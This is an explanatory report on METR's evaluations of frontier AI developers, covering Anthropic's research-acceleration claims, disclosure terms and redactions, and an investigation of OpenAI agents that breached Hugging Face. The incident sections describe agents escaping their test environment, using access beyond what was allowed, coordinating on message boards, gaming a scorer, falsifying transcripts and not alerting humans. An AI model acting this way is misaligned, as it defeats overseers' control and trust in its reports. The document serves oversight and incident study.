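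METR's next review did little to test that assumption. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They began the review before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators. A review like this can show that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence, but it is unlikely to uncover an event the company left out.

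### Checking the claim of "not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's most thorough check of a developer's disclosure concerned the speed of Anthropic's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production software. It also said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

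The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects that its AI is improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

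*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic sounded less certain in a private version of the August report, which METR had access to. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

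METR therefore judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded overall that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not simply false. But a reader checking whether Anthropic might have reached its own threshold would have concluded that it hadn't, while the company privately thought it might have.

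#### METR's own measurement

METR also tried to measure the speed-up for itself, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

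The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Calculation | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
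| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

By the main estimate, Anthropic progressed at nearly twice the earlier rate over one year. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work.

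Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the recent internal models undermines that argument and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. People outside the company who follow AI professionally had underestimated the acceleration. METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

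It is harder to tell how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR's guess is about 80%, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, is not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. A company whose researchers became faster would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that would speed up progress too. Tadepalli illustrates this with a simple model:

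software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast. So if Anthropic did expand its computing power for research in step with the help from AI, only part of the gain would be due to AI.

Tadepalli reasons from Anthropic's incentives, while METR saw internal data on what the company did. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, notes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI. Readers can therefore examine the estimate of the speed but largely have to trust METR about the cause.

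#### After the review

Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic did not give them as the reason.

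The episode shows that an outsider with the right documents can correct a developer's account of itself. METR found the understatement by comparing Anthropic's public wording with its private wording and figures. If Anthropic had left its doubts out of both versions, METR would have had to rely on the data it collected over the following 11 weeks. The correction appeared almost three months after the original claim, which may be acceptable for an estimate of research speed but would be far too late for a warning about stolen weights.

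### What METR had to take on trust

Much of METR's evidence comes from the companies' own statements. In the Frontier Risk Report, for example, METR argued for relying on the models' chain of thought partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. If a company was wrong about this, perhaps because the person answering did not know about some part of the training, a monitor might rely on reasoning that the training had made misleading.

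During the November assessment, METR received a great deal of data but, as Lorica notes, it also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Investigators who receive selected data cannot search the system themselves and come across something unexpected. They depend on the company to recognise what is relevant, and few people would think to include a security breach in data about research speed.

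METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its judgment in the Frontier Risk Report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices probably did little harm to an estimate of risk across the industry. They would do more harm in a channel for reporting incidents, because the first signs of an incident are often hard to prove and may concern only one company.

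The assessments also cover short periods. The Frontier Risk Report describes four weeks in February and March, and METR tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, between the two. METR investigated that attack afterwards, as a separate job. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, the next assessment might have found the evidence months later, provided OpenAI had noticed the attack, kept the records and shared them.

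The Frontier Risk Report did not cover Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer, although METR lists Amazon among its past partners. 80,000 Hours knew of no rule at xAI or DeepSeek requiring two people to approve access to model weights, so some of the companies METR has not assessed may be among the less secure. Because participants in the pilot could withdraw without public notice, outsiders cannot tell whether a company missing from the report refused to join or joined and then left.

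## Investigating the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident from inside

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best test so far of what outsiders can establish after an incident. It began eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, while the company's staff were still working out what had happened.

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off its hacking filters and meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But from 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents used Artifactory, a store of software packages in the company's research network, to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials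 that people had exposed online. By the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the facts came out

Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

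On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What the public learned |
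|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in; nobody knew whose it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible, apparently to steal test solutions |
| Late July | Both companies | Technical details of the attack; agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used message boards since May and had later taken over some of OpenAI's own systems |
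| 26 August | OpenAI | A full account, including warnings its staff had received before the attack |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | An outside study of how the agents behaved and why |

Hugging Face gave the fullest early account, a 23-page report that Fortune (2026) compared to a science fiction novel. OpenAI added only a seven-point update at the time and published its own 37-page report four weeks later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report was notably less technical. The report also left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

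The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own network, so it might have gone off even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. In that case, however, OpenAI could have kept the incident private.

### Whether any evaluator knew beforehand

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack. The company's technical report lists three occasions:

- **26 May.** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access.
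- **27 June.** A security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym test and noticed the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July.** After heavy traffic from the agents had knocked Artifactory offline, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, put fixes in place and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

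The public record does not show that any outside evaluator knew about these events before the agents reached Hugging Face. METR did not agree to investigate until 29 July, and neither of the August reports mentions an earlier outside witness. An evaluator could still have known but been barred by a confidentiality agreement from saying so. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, heard about one of the vulnerabilities on 6 July, but OpenAI does not say whether it told JFrog that its agents had been exploiting that vulnerability.

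There is little reason to think an evaluator could have noticed the incident. Only a few OpenAI staff used the internal model, and the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders did test GPT-5.6 Sol, but the early evidence was in security alerts and server records. OpenAI says that in early July even its incident-response managers either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance.

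An embedded evaluator who received security alerts might have done better. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the evaluator could have asked why the test was still running. The evaluator would also have needed someone outside the on-call team to tell, because that team already knew and had decided to carry on.

### Three investigators, six days

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. OpenAI invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for a total of six days at its offices.

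By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. They also had a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material. This access was for examining OpenAI's own data, so it was more like borrowed equipment than income. Still, few nonprofits could afford to spend that much on six days' work. OpenAI also let the team use its models ten times as fast on the last visit as on the first, so it largely decided how much of the evidence the team could analyse.

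The two sides had agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the attack: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the bad behaviour, and METR concluded that it had. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Forlini reports that OpenAI found a similar pattern, with 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board coming from the hardest 22%.

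METR could not run the internal model, an important source of evidence, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out replays like those AISI later ran with Mythos 5. METR could read the reasons the agents had written down, but it could not test whether different instructions would have stopped them.

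### What the agents were trying to do

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the main message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly.

The agents were also better organised than outsiders had known. Some handed out assignments, and one sent hundreds, about a tenth of all assignments posted on the board while it was active. Others looked for agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances on the test but would teach the group something.

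The investigation also changed the public account of the agents' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had announced that the models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They did not submit these flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

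This is more a change of emphasis than a correction of a mistake, which is how Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* treats it. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. By its classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact figures may be wrong. Still, OpenAI's first explanation had some basis, although it was incomplete.

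The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. This is discouraging for any plan to rely on AI systems to report other systems' misconduct.

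### How the return visits changed the report

The team's understanding improved so much between visits that a report published after the planned two days would have been seriously incomplete.

| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 285; the complete message board arrived late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and more time with the message board | A clearer picture of the agents' reasoning; evidence that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
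| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | A nearly complete record, a detailed chronology and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

During the second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts METR had been reading covered roughly 30% of the activity.

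METR asked for wider data on 3 August, but OpenAI said collecting all of it would take much longer. METR was prepared to publish anyway, with a warning that the data was incomplete. On 12 August, OpenAI invited the team back to study a much larger set of data.

How OpenAI chose the transcripts mattered as much as their number. It had assembled the earlier set by searching for signs of the break-in that it already knew about, so it could easily have missed agents that had done something unexpected. For the last visit, it ran a simple search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. When METR repeated its test on this larger set, it traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the others to a particular agent. OpenAI still chose the evidence, but METR could now check whether much was missing.

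The falsified entries were discovered only on the third visit, after METR's first search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI had not extended the work, METR would have published a study of the transcripts without knowing that agents had tampered with some of them.

### How far to trust the evidence

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that misstate what the agent did. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. The agents were mainly trying to deceive the automated scorer, but they also altered the records that human investigators would later read.

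METR cannot rule out more skilful falsification, because it would be harder to detect. It argues that if agents had tampered invisibly, there would probably also have been cases more skilful than the clumsy tests but less skilful than invisible tampering, and it saw none. This is reasonable, though it assumes that the agents improved gradually and that the search would have caught the intermediate cases.

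The copy of the message board may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator control of the system that held the board, so the agents could have deleted or rewritten messages first. METR thinks this is unlikely, because it saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and because they had little reason to do so. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

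Other gaps in the record have more ordinary causes. Agents' virtual machines sometimes reset and lost recent activity, and some transcripts end too soon. As a result, METR believes it saw a little over 90% of what happened on the board. It also never learned why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The most likely explanation is that something outside the test shut them down, a week before OpenAI noticed the attack.

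#### AI models as investigators

The team could not have read the transcripts themselves. Many contained several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each contained only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. METR therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading.

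These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One overlooked a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to take another look, suggested that the first had made it sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

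METR found no case of an analyst lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was forbidden, and it was now reading thousands of appeals for agents to help one another. A model from a different developer would have been less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read the unedited reasoning of its most secret systems, or allow a model with public weights to run on OpenAI's own computers.

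Some of the findings are therefore more reliable than others. The existence of the message board, the scale of the communication and the break-in itself are well supported, because METR could compare messages with transcripts and Hugging Face had its own evidence. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The findings about the agents' motives and how rarely they tried to deceive humans depend much more on the AI analysts' judgement.

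### What OpenAI left out of scope

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so in practice it studied a single week. The scope excluded the activity on message boards since May and everything the agents did after Hugging Face locked them out.

The agents' later actions were in some ways more alarming. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents broke out of their test environment, took control of one of the machines running it, and moved from there through the connected systems. In a separate test that day, agents using another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind. They used the keys to regain administrator control of Artifactory, took over a group of research computers, and may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal network to internet traffic.

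OpenAI covers all of this in about a page. It says it removed the agents' known footholds and began rebuilding the affected systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, noted that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI, or even having copied their own weights out. He doubted that they had. METR could not settle the question because it had no access to the relevant records.

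Before the investigation, METR had published a list of what it thought outsiders should examine after an incident like this. Three topics on that list fell outside its agreement with OpenAI: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence.

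METR therefore investigated the agents but not the company. The three early warnings are known only from OpenAI's own account, and no outsider has examined why its staff let the tests continue. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the warnings, and it conceded that some "could have triggered an earlier response". Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail, though California law may have required it to notify the state. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before both reports were published on the same day, so it did not vouch for anything in OpenAI's.

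### A precedent, and for what

Critics in the AI safety community were glad that OpenAI had let anyone in but thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They also objected that no outsider had examined the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and warned that using a model to investigate its own misconduct would fail completely if the model ever tried to protect the others. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, could redact the text and would decide whether to invite METR again.

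METR had anticipated part of this. It wrote in the report that it wanted to avoid discouraging companies from sharing information about incidents, and that this had influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. It praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while the company's own inquiry was under way, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations.

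Good evidence supports METR's view. OpenAI gave it unedited chains of thought, allowed two extra visits and let it publish a motive that differed from the company's original account. The report also describes its own weaknesses in unusual detail, and critics based their complaints on those disclosures. AISI and Anthropic brought in METR to review their own incidents that summer, so outside review of incidents may be spreading.

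But other companies can copy OpenAI's restrictions as easily as its openness. A developer that wanted to look cooperative could admit investigators, limit them to the week when the damage was already public, and keep them away from its managers' decisions. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the dates for that reason. It told METR that the period ran from the first time a model gained administrator access to Artifactory until the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's work is strong evidence about those events, but because of the dates, METR could not check whether OpenAI had disclosed everything.

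Gizmodo later reported on another swarm of rogue OpenAI agents that had not been disclosed, and complained that OpenAI could still limit what outside researchers learned. Some researchers have begun looking without permission. The programmer Willison describes a team that responded to the Hugging Face attack by searching the public internet for traces of other AI agents. Developers cannot restrict the scope of such a search, but it can find only agents that have already escaped.

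## What evaluators may publish: confidentiality, redaction and approval

In their private report to OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, according to METR. Evaluators often know far more than they can tell the public, and how much they can disclose depends largely on the terms they agreed to before they saw anything.

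### What the contracts control

The basic contract is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which defines what is confidential and limits what the evaluator may do with it. For the Frontier Risk Report, the Hugging Face investigation and the November assessment of Anthropic's research, a developer could remove any of its non-public information from what METR published. Non-public information covers much more than trade secrets. It includes training methods, but also a failed test, an ignored warning or a theft that nobody outside the company has heard of.

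If a developer can only redact, it can remove facts, but the evaluator can still publish its conclusion. A right of approval also lets the developer block a conclusion that rests on confidential facts.

Contracts can also cover whether the evaluator may disclose that the work took place, that the company removed anything from the report, or that the company pulled out. Outsiders who know that a company cut something important from a report can at least ask about it, which they can't do if they have never heard of the engagement.

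METR describes many of its terms in its reports, so it is possible to compare them:

| Engagement | Right of approval | Redaction power | Exit option | Redaction summary statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), with OpenAI | Yes, for OpenAI's communications and legal team | Part of the right of approval | None described | No, but a note disclosed the right of approval |
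| Summary for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), with Anthropic | Anthropic could edit the text; METR signed off the final version | Through editing | None described | No, but a note disclosed the editing |
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026), with four companies | No | Any non-public information about the company, which could also ask METR to anonymise it | Silent exit until the company approved the release of its information | Yes: no important redactions beyond those noted |
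| Hugging Face report (August 2026), with OpenAI | None described | Any non-public information | None described | Yes: no important redactions beyond those noted |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research (November 2026) | No; METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information | None described, though Anthropic could decline requests for data | Yes: Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

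### Approval, and influence without it

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's GPT-5 evaluation report before METR could publish it. METR said at the time that no other report on its website had required such approval. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and it said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so they should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

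In May 2026 METR called the absence of a right of approval over the Frontier Risk Report a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements. A month later, however, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same kind of NDA as for GPT-5, again with OpenAI's approval. These terms again applied because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, this time including raw chain of thought and new answers to the questionnaire METR had used for the Frontier Risk Report.

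The May and June terms may differ more because of the type of report than because of OpenAI's attitude. The Frontier Risk Report covered four companies, and if each had held a right of approval, any one of them could have blocked the whole report. An evaluation of a single model does not have that problem, and the developer usually wants to publish the result alongside its launch material.

For example, METR drafted a summary of its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the text that appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR could refuse to sign a summary it thought misleading, but Anthropic could omit anything it did not want in the system card. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence. METR relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its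 own (METR, 2026).

A company can influence a report even if it has no right to approve it. OpenAI could only redact the Hugging Face report, but it also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of these changes may have made the report more accurate. METR had left the tone of an earlier report unchanged, although OpenAI could have blocked that one. To judge how much a developer shaped a report, readers need to know about its comments as well as its formal powers.

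### Leaving without a trace

Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the pilot agreements for the Frontier Risk Report, says METR produced a private report for each company and a public report on all of them. Each company received its private report before it approved the release of any of its non-public information, and it could withdraw silently until it gave that approval. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore leave without the public ever learning that it had taken part.

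The exit option also weakened METR's position in disputes over redactions, because a company could still leave while the two sides were settling what METR could disclose. METR mentions no threats to leave, but it says that its need for good relationships with the companies was one reason it offered the silent exit, and also led it to set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. A reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

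METR may have had little choice, since it was asking rival companies to join an untried process, and a company is more likely to agree to an experiment if it can leave without embarrassment. METR also said openly that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Announcing an engagement when it starts is one simple protection. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. If that team left early, journalists would ask why, even if the contract stopped METR from explaining.

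### What OpenAI and Anthropic removed

OpenAI told METR that it set the limit of thirty excerpts to protect its intellectual property. Raw reasoning can show a competitor how a model works through problems, and a competitor with enough of it could train its own model to do the same. METR paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed part of the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others, and some figures, including details about transcript length.

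Paraphrase was a reasonable compromise, but readers cannot check METR's interpretation of the paraphrased passages against the original words. This matters because the report's account of why the agents attacked depends on how METR interpreted their reasoning, which was sometimes obscure. METR marked the phrases whose meaning it was unsure of.

Readers know about the limit because METR and Redwood Research got OpenAI to agree at the outset that they could describe the broad scope and terms of the work. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe the gap. Readers could then learn from the redaction summary statement whether anything important had been removed without an agreed description.

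Anthropic removed much more from the November report. It had given METR exceptional access, including data on the computing power used for each part of training and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

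Mowshowitz particularly regretted the redaction of the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI research from speeding up further. METR found none that would, but readers cannot see its reasoning. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them if the report could not have been published otherwise. He also urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa points out that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it. METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

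METR had earlier played a different role, judging the cuts that Anthropic made to its own documents. It read both versions of the company's first sabotage report and commented on the redaction decisions (METR, 2025). It also assessed the redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6 against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). Readers get some assurance when an outsider has seen the missing text and can say whether the cuts were justified. A similar review of the November redactions would be useful, preferably by someone other than METR, since its own report was at issue.

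### What the summary statement can conceal

The Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report open with nearly identical statements that, except where METR notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies in the pilot still cut a number of details that METR found interesting and that supported its main claims. METR did not mention the individual cuts because it thought its conclusions held without those details, which it calls a subjective decision.

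The statement works well for an estimate of risk. If METR is honest and its judgement is sound, a reader who saw the missing details would probably reach the same estimate.

A statement that nothing important to a report's conclusions was removed works less well for an incident, because the incident may be unrelated to those conclusions. Suppose METR was measuring the speed of a company's research and learned by chance that someone had stolen a model's weights. The company could remove the sentence about the theft, and METR could still truthfully state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, because the theft had no bearing on research speed.

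The November terms were somewhat better, since METR could also disclose the bare fact that Anthropic had used its redaction rights. This would be useful if a report had only one redaction, but if most of the key evidence had been redacted, readers would have no reason to suspect that one of the gaps concealed an incident.

An evaluator could close this loophole by negotiating for a separate statement on whether the company had removed any reference to an incident, whatever the subject of the report. The statement would not have to describe the incident, but the company might still resist, because a "yes" would immediately prompt questions from journalists and regulators.

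### Codenames and silos inside METR

METR's own rules also limit how widely information can be shared. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and begins the names of documents and chat channels with their level. The rules cover unreleased models as well as METR's relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding.

When a company shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can run it and read its output. They work on a copy of METR's testing software that other staff cannot open.

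New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about meeting titles shown on screens outside conference rooms, and about betting in public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge. They should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because somebody could work out by elimination which models it does have. If a reporter asked whether METR had been testing a company's model when a rumoured incident happened, staff could not safely say yes or no.

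The policy also includes the rule "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info." Staff may make specific points that public evidence supports, for example that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. They should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to being able to do a certain task, except in official communication. This makes sense because METR works with several competitors, and an offhand remark from someone there could reveal one company's progress to another.

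The same rules can stop a concern from spreading. Suppose a researcher finds that a developer's answers do not match its model's transcripts, and thinks it is probably a misunderstanding. A year earlier, a colleague on another project saw something similar at the same company and thought the same. Together the two cases would look like a pattern, but neither researcher can read the other's transcripts, and the codename may hide that both cases involve one company. Only someone who can see both projects could connect them.

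METR's leaders presumably have such a view, and the exception for official communication leaves them a way to speak. But METR's account of its policy does not explain how staff would raise a concern about a developer with them. It describes a chat channel where staff report possible lapses in confidentiality, and a log of slips and near misses, but nothing comparable for suspicions about a company. METR may have an unpublished procedure for this. If it doesn't, it could easily add one, and the procedure would not require telling anyone outside the organisation.

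### What other evaluators disclose

Apollo Research shares information with as few people as is practical. It treats each new project as secret at the highest level by default, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it. Under its published rules on conflicts of interest, Apollo takes no grants or investment from the organisations it evaluates, keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. These norms govern Apollo's own conduct and do not show what its clients may approve or remove. In its pilot at OpenAI, however, Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

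SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, published a full report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose evaluation METR could publish only with OpenAI's approval. The summary of SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* discloses that a "railfree" variant of the model found a way past certain systems that check orders for synthetic DNA, though a criminal would find the method inconvenient. An evaluator can evidently publish a fairly detailed and unflattering finding even on a subject where one would expect much secrecy.

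The nearest thing to a common standard is an open letter from September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. Its main conditions are:

- Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings.
- The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
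- Each developer should admit several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work.

METR's recent reports meet much of this. But an evaluator does not seem to have full editorial control if a company can remove any non-public fact, unless the phrase covers only the conclusions. The silent exit also limits openness, because although METR disclosed the option, readers could not learn whether anyone had used it.

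The letter asks that evaluators be able to assess "any significant incidents of real-world harm". Read literally, this wording could exclude an incident in which an agent escaped its controls inside a company but staff caught it before it did any damage.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's criteria for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that six METR staff have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. The November report shows that a company can remove most of the evidence for an evaluator's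 conclusions without changing the conclusions themselves.

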